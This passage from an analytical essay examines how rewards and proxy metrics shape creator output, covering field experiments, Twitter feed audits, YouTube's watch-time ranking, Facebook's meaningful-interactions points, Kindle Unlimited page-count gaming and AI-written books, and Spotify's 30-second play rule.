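|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of posting, relative to control | 13.0% | 16.2% | 18.3% | 19.7% |

The 13% increase in the first column combines the effect of the two-cent reward with the effect of being asked to post, because the control group never saw the task, titled "Post a Video". Comparing the reward levels isolates the effect of the money. Quadrupling the reward made people only about 6% more likely to post, though that is still notable for an extra five cents. The study did not measure the quality of the videos, and creators could collect the reward by posting any video.

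Extra exposure had a weaker effect relative to its size. CUHK Business School describes an experiment in which a platform gave more than 480,000 small creators 266% more exposure than a control group. They gained 290% more new followers but made only 5.9% more content. Quality didn't fall, but the researchers measured it by likes, comments and forwards, which are forms of engagement.

Mummalaneni and colleagues found a smaller response on Twitter. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of 1.6 million users' tweets by 16, and kept another 3.2 million users as a control group. The boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, and the control group received 269. Over the following two weeks, the boosted users wrote 1.7% more tweets and spent 1% more time on the site.

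The boost was uneven, which these averages don't show. The median user received eight engagements in both groups, so the experiment gave many people little extra attention to respond to. This unevenness also makes the effect of one more like hard to estimate. A simple calculation suggests that about 670 extra engagements produce one extra tweet, while a model that allows users to differ puts the average at about 24. Diminishing returns could explain part of the gap, since the simple calculation gives most weight to the accounts that gained the most engagement. The study doesn't assess what the extra tweets contained.

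More direct evidence of diminishing returns comes from Reddit, where most people post anonymously and earn nothing. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) used bots to add comments written by a language model to randomly chosen posts. Three comments raised the recipients' quality-weighted posting by 15% over the next week, but six had no effect on average.

Srinivasan attributes the second result partly to bad comments. Reddit users were more likely to downvote comments in the six-comment group and to accuse the commenters of being bots. Well-received comments increased posting, while badly received ones reduced it. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't randomize how other users received the comments. In hostile forums, comments may get more downvotes and posters may be more likely to give up anyway. The treated groups were also small. The accounts wrote about 6,000 comments,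 enough for at most 2,000 posts at three comments each.

Srinivasan also compared Reddit users before and after one of their posts became popular, and found that they posted 183% more per day over the following month. The first 20 upvotes mattered much more than the next 200. On TikTok the increase was 190%. These estimates are less reliable than the experimental one, because someone who has just learned to make better videos might become popular and also post more. Srinivasan argues that the response rises too suddenly and fades too quickly for that to be the main cause.

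If the first few likes matter most, a platform can increase supply by spreading attention widely, even though some of it will go to poor content. Srinivasan's model supports this, much as Chen and colleagues' model supported using reach to motivate newcomers. A viewer-side test would measure the loss to viewers from seeing those weaker posts but not the extra supply.

These four experiments gave creators more money or attention for whatever they already made, without changing what the platform measured. The results are therefore good evidence that rewards affect how much creators produce, but they can't show whether creators would start padding videos if watch time replaced clicks.

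A payout formula would be easier to test than a ranking objective, because the platform can pay two creators by different rules without merging two rankings. It could tell some creators they will be paid for watch time and others that they will be paid for high survey ratings, then ask independent viewers to judge the videos both groups make. Sharing a fixed pool would link the groups' earnings, so each group would need its own.

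### What Twitter's ranking rewarded

An audit can show which existing posts a ranking favours without changing the platform. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

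The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
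| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but its ranking didn't match their preferences for political content. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so an ordinary test judged by time spent would have favoured it.

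Milli and colleagues also built a third feed based on stated preference, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

The audit shows which tweets Twitter's ranking amplified, but not how the ranking changed what people wrote. Both feeds drew on tweets by people who had spent years under engagement ranking. If that had taught everyone to write more angrily, the chronological feed would be angrier too, and the comparison would miss the change. The same problem arose in the padding example, where viewers kept on the old ranking still saw padded videos. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects may be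 larger for this reason.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests how the mismatch could sustain itself. It found that the feed on X (formerly Twitter) amplified engaging content that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It proposes that users reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts. The audit's evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it causally. If this explanation is right, a creator can gain reach by provoking people who would rather not see the post.

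### Simulated creators

In a simulation, a researcher can change the ranking for everyone and see the effects without harming a real platform. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, built such a simulation of a short-video service. Simulated users watch, skip and like videos, and a recommender responds to what they do. The simulation represents each video by numbers that measure features such as the strength of its opening, and language models can write users' profiles or plan creators' next posts.

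In one set of runs, some creators followed a fixed three-day plan while others received plans from GPT-4 based on current trends and their own results. Watch time was nearly the same, at 9.68 seconds per video with the fixed plan and 9.67 with GPT-4's. Revenue from viewers' gifts was 3.6% higher with GPT-4's plans, but this difference was smaller than the typical variation between runs. In another set, GPT-4 predicted trends so that the platform could promote them early. Watch time rose by 1.3%, and views became more concentrated on a few videos.

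The simulation leaves out much of the response that a platform would need to predict. It fixes each user's probability of creating videos at the start, and the 90% who are pure consumers never post, so changing the rewards can't attract new creators or drive existing ones out. Creators can change subject, but GPT-4 is instructed to choose a trending hashtag "to ride", so any crowding into popular subjects would partly reflect that instruction.

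Hashtag diversity was also identical to three decimal places whether or not the platform promoted trends. Zhang, Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that promotion raised engagement without narrowing the range of topics. It may equally mean that the simulated creators didn't respond to the promotion.

The results also depend heavily on how the researchers describe the users. Replacing simple template profiles with profiles written by a language model cut average watch time by about 16%, roughly twelve times the effect of promoting predicted trends. Zhang, Lin and colleagues say the model still needs to be checked against a real platform's records.

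A better simulation could use the field experiments to model how creators respond to pay or exposure. To simulate a change in the measure itself, the platform would also need to know how easily creators can produce bait and how many would choose to. The viewer-side test didn't provide either fact, so the platform would have to assume what it was trying to find out.

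## Company records of ranking changes at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018 each adopted a new ranking objective across the whole site, which gave creators a much stronger reason to respond than a small test would have. Both changes redistributed reach but did not change payout formulas. Most of the evidence comes from inside the companies. YouTube published announcements, and its engineers later gave interviews. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed a large set of the company's internal documents in 2021.

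### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that people were likely to click. YouTube (2021) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but it shows someone in a room talking about the match. The next suggestion is similar, and the fan finds the footage only after several more clicks. A system that counts clicks gives the misleading videos as much credit as the real highlights, while one that counts watch time gives them very little if the fan leaves quickly.

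YouTube told creators in September 2012 that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. Creators known as the "Reply Girls" had put such thumbnails on replies to popular videos, so that YouTube would suggest the replies to the same viewers. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer, told WNYC Studios that counting clicks was like a camera shop recommending whatever most people buy, while measuring watch time was like asking customers afterwards how much they liked the camera. But watch time is weaker evidence than a customer's stated opinion, because someone may sit through eight minutes of padding to reach an answer without liking any of it.

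YouTube began using watch time to rank suggested videos in March 2012 and extended it to search in October. Until then, search had relied mainly on views and likes, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012). Views plunged after the March change. Business Insider reports that Goodrow felt some panic until the data showed that as many people as ever were visiting the site and watch time was rising. One angry creator expected to have to "go back to work", although creators still earned the same share of ad revenue.

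YouTube described the result as "less clicking, more watching" and took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. But a recommender built to increase watch time will probably increase it whether or not viewers are happier. The steady number of visitors is better evidence, because the recommender wasn't directly maximizing it. It suggests that the change didn't drive people away, but it doesn't suggest that they liked the new suggestions more.

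Reports from the time disagree on how much viewing changed. Business Insider cites a rise from one minute per view to four in the year to May 2012. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* gives a rise from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, and adds that total time on the site fell, which contradicts YouTube. Either account could be true given Softpedia's averages, since total watch time would fall only if views dropped by more than 14%. YouTube had the records to settle this, but its announcements gave no totals from before and after the change.

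The new objective also counted what people watched next. Suppose viewers watch all of a ten-minute documentary and then leave the site, while others watch a five-minute first episode and half of them go on to watch three more five-minute episodes. The documentary leads to 10 minutes of viewing per viewer, and the first episode leads to an average of 12.5. A creator could therefore gain reach by making a series and ending each episode with a reason to watch the next.

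Creators had noticed the change by September, but they disagreed about what it rewarded. Some told YouTube they were shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger percentage, while others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could fail. Four years later, Tubefilter's *WTF Is Watch Time?!* (2016) advised creators to focus on average view duration, or how many minutes a typical viewer watches. This measure favours longer videos even when they hold attention less well. If viewers watch three minutes of a four-minute video and five minutes of a twelve-minute one, the longer video scores higher, even though viewers leave before the halfway point.

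These anecdotes are the only evidence in YouTube's announcements that creators responded to the ranking change. The announcements don't report whether new uploads got longer or better. Later trends in video length can't isolate the effect of the ranking change, because from late 2015 the ten-minute advertising threshold gave creators another reason to make longer videos. YouTube later added satisfaction surveys to its ranking signals.

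### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would do more to help people interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

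Facebook called its new proxy "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave each kind of interaction a number of points.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

According to CNN, which describes the weights for the first half of 2018, "significant" meant at least five different words or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Replies to event invitations earned 15 points according to CNN and up to 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. To rank a post, Facebook predicted how likely it was to produce each kind of interaction.

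An example with invented numbers shows how this could favour an argument. It assumes that interactions between friends count in full.

| Responses from 100 viewers | Family photo | Divisive article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 20 | 10 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 8 |
| Points if the people are friends | 80 | 300 |
| Points if the people are strangers | 24 | 90 |

The photo gets twice as many likes, but the article scores far more points because people argue about it. The article would still score higher if the people arguing were all strangers and the people responding to the photo were friends. A five-word insult scores the same as a five-word message of congratulation.

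Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Staff also found that people considered material shared by close contacts more meaningful, so the proxy seems to have captured part of the target. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

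### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list that made fun of things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed.

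BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in persuading Facebook to change its ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Divisive publishers could lose traffic too. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% over the same period, compared with 12% for ABC News. Facebook had set out to show fewer posts from publishers of all kinds, so the reward for provocation may have reduced some publishers' losses without fully offsetting them.

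European political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to suit the platform. The researchers also heard complaints from Taiwan and India.

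These accounts of a supply response are unusually direct because they come from people who chose what to post and knew why. But those people had a reason to blame Facebook for campaigning they might have done anyway. The 80% figure is one team's own estimate, and Hagey and Horwitz don't mention any count of the team's posts.

### The internal research and the fixes

Facebook's data scientists studied both what publishers told them and what was spreading. They concluded that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new objective rewarded heavily. They paid particular attention to "downstream MSI", a component that raised a post's ranking if Facebook predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore gain reach because Facebook predicted that people its author had never met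 would argue about it.

Early tests suggested that weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Staff proposed extending it to other subjects, and Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore using MSI, its proxy, to judge a change meant to correct MSI. A fix that removed arguments would lower MSI by design, so Facebook was more likely to reject a fix under this rule if it worked well.

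Facebook also changed how it weighted emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that each reaction had counted as five likes since 2017, so part of the reward for anger predated the 2018 change. By November 2019, an internal study quoted in Canal Meio's copy of the article had found that angry, laughing and surprised reactions were more common on civic and health misinformation than on other civic and health posts. Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero by October 2020, according to a Washington Post (2021) report from Poland. In August 2021, the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

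Facebook disputed the wider conclusions people drew from the documents. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz, pointing to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, told The Washington Post that if Facebook were the main cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook was popular. Zuckerberg argued that advertisers don't want to appear beside angry content. These responses don't address the narrower complaint that the ranking gave parties and publishers a reason to post more attacks. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, came closer to accepting that complaint when he said, "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

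Facebook's staff could see how many people each post reached, which outsiders can't, so their findings about what spread deserve considerable weight. But many of the documents came from employees whose job was to find problems, and the public has only part of the record. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists 37 files that Gizmodo released, but Gizmodo withheld two notes from a series explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information. The files include surveys connected with a 2018 ranking experiment. Even the full results of that experiment would reveal little about how publishers responded, as with other tests on viewers.

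### Outside studies of posts and sharing

Poland offers the most direct check on what the parties told Facebook. Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender examined the posts of major Polish parties for The Washington Post. He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before, which supports the claim that the reward had changed. The changes in the parties' own posts match their account less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The team that reported the shift to 80% may have worked for another party or used unofficial pages, which Batorski did not examine.

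Rossini, Southern and colleagues (2023), in *Unleash Britain's Potential (To Go Negative)*, classified 3,560 Facebook posts by British parties and their leaders, and found more attacks in the 2019 election campaign than in 2017. Attacks also drew more engagement. But there were two years of bitter dispute over Brexit between the campaigns, and Rossini and colleagues had predicted the increase partly for that reason. With only two elections and one platform, the study can't separate the effect of Brexit from that of the ranking change.

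Norwegian data cover more years and more platforms. In a 2026 article in *New Media & Society*, Larsson analysed 89,791 posts by nine parties from 2013 to 2024 and found that negativity rose on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. A change to Facebook's ranking doesn't easily explain a rise on all three, unless parties wrote for Facebook and posted the same material elsewhere. In *Meet the new boss*, a study of the right-wing populist Progress Party's Facebook posts, Larsson found that negativity grew especially after a new leader took over in 2021.

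The larger Norwegian study also found that negative posts lost their early advantage in engagement on Facebook. This does not necessarily contradict the internal claims, because the study measured engagement by likes, which earned only one point each under MSI. A post could lose likes and still gain reach if more people argued in the comments.

Together, these studies do not confirm the parties' central claim. Parties in Britain and Norway became more negative, but that had other plausible causes, and the two largest Polish parties didn't make the reported shift in 2018.

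The evidence is stronger that the change affected which posts people shared. Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, used Meta's data on American users from 2017 to 2019. The gap in engagement between unreliable and reliable news had been stable for months, then widened abruptly at the January 2018 update. A gradual political trend is unlikely to explain such a sudden shift. However, the study measures how users engaged with articles, so it can't show whether publishers changed what they wrote.

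*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that posts by local Republican parties in the United States received twice as many shares as those by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that Republican engagement rose on Facebook in the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. Twitter is a rough comparison group, so this difference makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely cause. But the rise came more than half a year after Facebook announced its 2018 algorithm change, and Reuning has said that the cause can't be established without access to the algorithm.

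The clearest sign of a supply response is that pages posted less than earlier trends projected. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They compared posts after January 2018 with a projection of earlier trends. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected, while the number of political posts barely differed from the projection. These figures imply that total posts were about 13% below the projection. Since politics made up about 18% of posts on average, non-political posts must have been about 16% below it.

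Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook filtered out non-political posts with little engagement, but their data cover what pages published, not what appeared in feeds. A more natural reading is that non-political pages posted less once their posts reached fewer people, much as YouTube's children's channels did after losing ad income. If so, the feed could have become more political without any party or publisher writing more political posts.

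This estimate has no unaffected comparison group either, and Zaman and colleagues warn that elections and other changes to Facebook could have influenced it. For example, Facebook had already started to favour posts from friends and family in June 2016, and a gardening or celebrity page that became less active in 2018 may have been responding to that earlier change. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) adds that platforms often introduce ranking changes gradually and around major events such as elections, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one change.

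## Fixed pools for books and music: Kindle Unlimited and Spotify

Amazon changed the payout formula itself, unlike YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018. Until July 2015, its e-book subscription, Kindle Unlimited, paid authors for each book borrowed, and since then it has paid them for each page read. Authors adapted to both rules, and some found ways to be paid for pages that nobody had read.

### Pay per borrow

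Amazon launched Kindle Unlimited in July 2014 at $9.99 a month. Authors who sold their e-books only through Amazon could enrol them and share a monthly fund. Once a subscriber had read 10% of a book, its author earned one share, whatever the book's length. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* points out that a ten-page story earned its share almost as soon as someone opened it. The author of a 400-page novel earned the same amount only once the reader reached page 40.

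The value of a share depended on the number of borrows. Packer, in *Kindle Unlimited authors’ payout slumps to $1.33 for October*, reports that the fund grew from $4.7 million in August 2014 to $5.5 million in October, while the payment per borrow fell from $1.54 to $1.33. Those figures imply that borrows rose from about 3.1 million to 4.1 million. Amazon had originally set October's fund at $3 million, which would have paid about $0.73 per borrow. The pool is fixed for authors, but Amazon can enlarge it and does so when the rate looks too low.

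The rule encouraged authors to cut books into pieces. According to The Fussy Librarian's *Big changes on Kindle Unlimited royalties*, serials became more common, with perhaps two chapters in the first instalment and eight to ten instalments in all. At $1.40 per borrow, roughly the rate by mid-2015, a reader who finished a ten-part serial earned its author $14, against $1.40 for the same text published as one novel. In Jeong's *Bad romance*, a 2018 investigation for The Verge, the author and blogger David Gaughran said that opportunists also produced eight-page recipe and diet books, which annoyed readers who had expected a real book.

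Short books could still be good. One author, commenting on a blog post by the novelist Hugh Howey, reported earning more than $350,000 in just under a year, largely from hundreds of short stories, and said readers had wanted them. If so, the stories were a supply response rather than gaming. The formula didn't distinguish a good short story from an eight-page diet book, because it paid for both after a reader had read about a page.

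### Pay per page

Amazon told authors that paying the same for every book might not provide a "strong enough alignment between the interests of authors and readers". From 1 July 2015 it divided the fund by pages read, counting each page only the first time a subscriber read it. The table compares the two rules at $1.40 per borrow and $0.0058 per page, the July 2015 rate given in Jane Friedman's *Amazon KDP Select Per Page Payout Slips to Below Half a Penny*.

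| What the subscriber reads | Pay per borrow | Pay per page |
|---|---|---|
| All of a 20-page story | $1.40 | $0.12 |
| All of a 400-page novel | $1.40 | $2.32 |
| Half of the novel | $1.40 | $1.16 |
| The first 30 pages of the novel | Nothing | $0.17 |

At these rates, a book that subscribers finished earned more under the new rule only if it was longer than about 240 pages. Authors may have expected a higher rate, because Amazon's announcement, reprinted by BroadwayWorld, illustrated the rule with a $10 million fund and 100 million pages, or ten cents a page. But subscribers had read 1.9 billion pages in June, as Packer noted at the time, so a fund of $11 million would pay little more than half a cent a page.

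Authors disagreed about what the new formula rewarded, as YouTube's creators had about watch time. In *Why KU Short Fiction Still Makes Sense*, Howey describes turning to short stories and serials because he expected Amazon to drop the flat payment. He reasoned that subscribers abandon most of the books they borrow, and that six 10,000-word stories take about as much work as one 60,000-word novel but give an author six chances to find a reader who keeps going. He argued that padding a novel would be a mistake because a bored reader stops, and the author isn't paid for the remaining pages.

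The author with the $350,000 income replied that they would switch to novels and box sets. If a 200-page novel had 1,000 borrows and a set of 20-page stories had 1,000 borrows in total, readers who gave up a fifth of the way through the novel would still have read 40 pages each, twice the length of a whole story. That comparison assumes the novel gets as many borrows as all the stories combined, while Howey's case depends on the stories getting more. Neither author had data to settle this, so they made opposite plans from the same rule.

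Early reports suggest that payment by the page raised income from long books. The thriller writer J. A. Konrath made $2,892 from one novel in July 2015 and, according to Overland, earned more when paid per page than per borrow. The crime writer Stefania Mattana told the magazine that royalties had fallen on her shorter works and risen on her longer ones. Earnings reports volunteered by a few writers are weaker evidence than a count of what authors went on to write.

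Pages read is a better proxy than borrows, since a reader who dislikes a book usually stops. It still misses some of what readers value. Another commenter on Howey's post mentioned picture books, which cost a lot to illustrate and have 20 or 30 pages. A child may ask for one every night for a year, but the author earns a few cents for the first reading and nothing for the rest.

### A page reached and a page read

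Amazon couldn't observe reading, so it used the position in the book that the reader's device reported. In April 2016, the security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* that the service paid according to the furthest page the reader had synchronized. Someone who jumped from page 1 to page 1,000 counted as having read the whole book.

Publishers found many ways to make readers jump ahead. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* lists several: moving the table of contents to the back, putting dozens of languages in one file so that readers had to skip to their own, and offering prizes through a link to the last page. Other operators faked the reading. In September 2017 Amazon filed demands for arbitration over five alleged schemes. According to Quartz, Amazon accused a British service of using bots and "clickfarms" to inflate page counts, and accused someone with hundreds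 of customer accounts of offering authors fake reads for 40% of the proceeds.

Fake reads paid well because a single account could draw more from the pool than it put in. Amazon capped payments at 3,000 pages per book per reader, and by 2018 a book of that length earned almost $14 each time someone reached the end, as Jeong reports. A subscription cost $9.99 a month, so an operator who paid for an account could recover the fee with one long book and profit on the next.

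The money came mainly from other authors. If the fund is $11 million and bots add 100 million pages to the 1.9 billion that subscribers read, the rate per page falls by 5%, and about $550,000 goes to the bots' operators. Schneier concluded that the fraud didn't affect Amazon's own profits. A reader of his blog objected that Amazon had been raising the fund to keep the rate steady, in which case Amazon bore part of the loss. Later figures are consistent with such a policy. The rate was $0.00419 in August 2017, when the American fund was $19.4 million, and Written Word Media's *KDP Global Fund Payouts* gives $0.004303 for June 2025, when the global fund was $58.1 million. Nobody outside Amazon can tell what the rate would have been without the fraud.

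### Padding a book and faking a reading

Real authors also took advantage of the page rule, through a practice called book stuffing. Romance writers in particular padded a new title with older novels or ghostwritten stories until it reached 2,000 or 3,000 pages. Many promised a new novella at the end. Jeong describes a private chat group whose members discussed how to stuff books and bought and sold ghostwritten text.

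When someone reads 3,000 pages of recycled romance, Amazon records the pages correctly, but pages read is not the same as value to the reader. Profiting from that difference exploits a proxy. Using a bot to turn the pages, or a link to carry a reader past them, falsifies the measurement itself. Even a proxy that tracked value perfectly would fail just as badly if its records were false.

These problems need different remedies. Better measurement catches false readings. For example, commenters on Schneier's post suggested counting only pages opened in sequence, or flagging a customer who usually reads 75 pages a day and suddenly reads 450. Neither check would catch a padded compilation that people actually read. A limit on recycled material would address the compilation but not a bot that "reads" an original novel.

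Many stuffed books did both at once. A reader who borrowed a compilation for the new novella at the back might skip straight to it, and the device could then report thousands of unread pages as read. The reader got the novella they wanted, but the author had placed it where reaching it could inflate the count. Some authors also put a link at the front that led to a mailing-list form at the back. Jeong found it unclear whether such links still worked by 2018, and Amazon maintained that its system recorded pages with "high precision".

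Padding is also hard to define because respectable publishers often end novels with a preview of the next one or a bonus story. Critics of stuffing objected mainly to the bait and to the proportions, since the original work might be a small fraction of what the reader borrowed.

### Amazon's repairs

Amazon had already prevented authors from earning more by using large type, because it counted pages at a standard font size and line spacing, in most cases starting from chapter 1. It later revised the count, and by March 2019 its help text, reproduced in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Royalties in Kindle Unlimited and Kindle Owners’ Lending Library* (2019), described a third version and the 3,000-page cap.

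The cap limits what one false reading can earn, but it also gives stuffers a length to aim for, and Jeong found titles that reached it. In 2018 some authors campaigned for a cap of 1,000 pages, which would have cut a book's maximum earnings per reader from almost $14 to less than $5. Gaughran, who didn't join them, describes them in *Amazon Faces Test Of Book Stuffing Policy* as people who knew the cap was imperfect but preferred it to doing nothing.

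Amazon instead tightened its content rules in June 2018 (Indies Unlimited, *New Amazon Rules on eBook Bonus Content*, 2018). Under the current version, in Amazon's *Bonus Content*, extra material should make up no more than around 10% of a book and must come at the end. It also bans disruptive links and promises of gifts. A separate rule forbids authors from rewarding subscribers for reading their books.

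Amazon enforced its rules unevenly. During its 2016 crackdown, it blocked a book by the established novelist Walter Jon Williams because the table of contents was near the end. He had put it there so shoppers would see more of the story in the free preview, and Amazon restored the book after he complained. According to Gaughran's *Kindle Unlimited*, automated checks introduced in late 2017 seemed to catch more innocent authors than cheats. In June and July 2018, Amazon removed the books of several bestselling romance authors whom critics had accused of stuffing. Gaughran writes that the charts improved for a month or two but filled up again by September, and that he had heard of banned publishers returning under new names.

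Gaughran campaigned against the stuffers and competes with them for readers, so his account is partisan, and a bestseller chart is a rough measure of fraud. But one would expect the pattern he describes when a platform removes offenders and leaves the reward in place, as Amazon did by continuing to pay by the page.

### Books written by machines

Stuffing required old books or ghostwriters, but since 2023 language models have supplied new text for almost nothing. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts monthly e-book releases on Amazon at about 120,000 in late 2022 and about 300,000 by late 2025. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Readers used those books less than others, but the increase in releases also brought more books that found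 a modest audience, and readers gained slightly overall.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. In a fifth of them, the software classed more than 25% of the text as machine-written. Those books accounted for 12.1% of sales in the period around their launch. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

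The study also reports that the number of novels selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. This comparison overstates the fall in revenue per book because the sample excludes books from before 2023. It therefore starts with a few new releases and ends with three years of books, many of them past their best-selling months. A fairer test compares revenue from each book's first 90 days on sale, plus any preorders. By that measure, novels with no detected AI text still earned less per book in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where their revenue rose by 35% and AI text had spread least.

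Kindle Unlimited may have made it harder for human-written books to compete with AI-generated ones. In genres where more of the books were available through the subscription, human-written books' lead in sales share over books with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that each new book competes with the others for a shared pool of borrows. Subscribers also pay nothing extra to try an unknown author. But the data cover sales, not pages read, and the genres with the most subscription reading may simply be the ones where formulaic plots are easiest to generate. Cheap AI text would have attracted new publishers under any formula that pays for volume.

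Most of this is neither stuffing nor fraud, because a machine-written novel that people buy and finish has earned credit for its pages by the same test as any other novel. The theory of Zhu and colleagues fits better because it predicts that a pool shared in proportion to a measure will attract anyone who can produce a little of that measure very cheaply.

Amazon has responded by limiting uploads without changing the formula. In September 2023 it cut the number of new titles to three a day, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* that a limit of ten titles followed in 2025, and that since 21 September 2026 the limit has been two new titles a week in each format. That allows at most 104 new e-books a year. One romance author reportedly released more than 200 novels in a single year, so the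 new limit constrains the most prolific publishers. Since Amazon pays by the page, it also gives them a reason to make each title longer.

Amazon also requires publishers to tell it about AI-generated text. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared archived copies of that rule and found the wording unchanged since September 2023, despite reports that Amazon had tightened it. None of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample had a notice for readers about whether it contained AI text.

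In October 2026 Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ and added audiobooks in the United States, including some read by a synthetic voice. Authors earned $71.1 million from the service that month, according to notices collected in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* says that the fund now pays for pages listened to as well as pages read. Unlike a page, which the reader has to turn, an audiobook can keep playing after the listener has fallen asleep.

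### Thirty seconds of music

Music services have always had that problem. Spotify pools its subscription and advertising income and divides the part set aside for recordings among rights holders by their share of plays. A play counts once it reaches 30 seconds, whether the track lasts one minute or twenty. Amazon's original rule similarly paid the author a flat sum once a reader passed a threshold. An hour of listening produces 10 paid plays if the tracks last six minutes, 20 if they last three, and 116 if they last 31 seconds.

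In 2014 the funk band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of silent tracks just over 30 seconds long, and asked fans to play it on repeat overnight. The album earned about $20,000 before Spotify took it down. The play count was accurate because real fans had played the tracks, but the assumption that a play means someone is listening was false.

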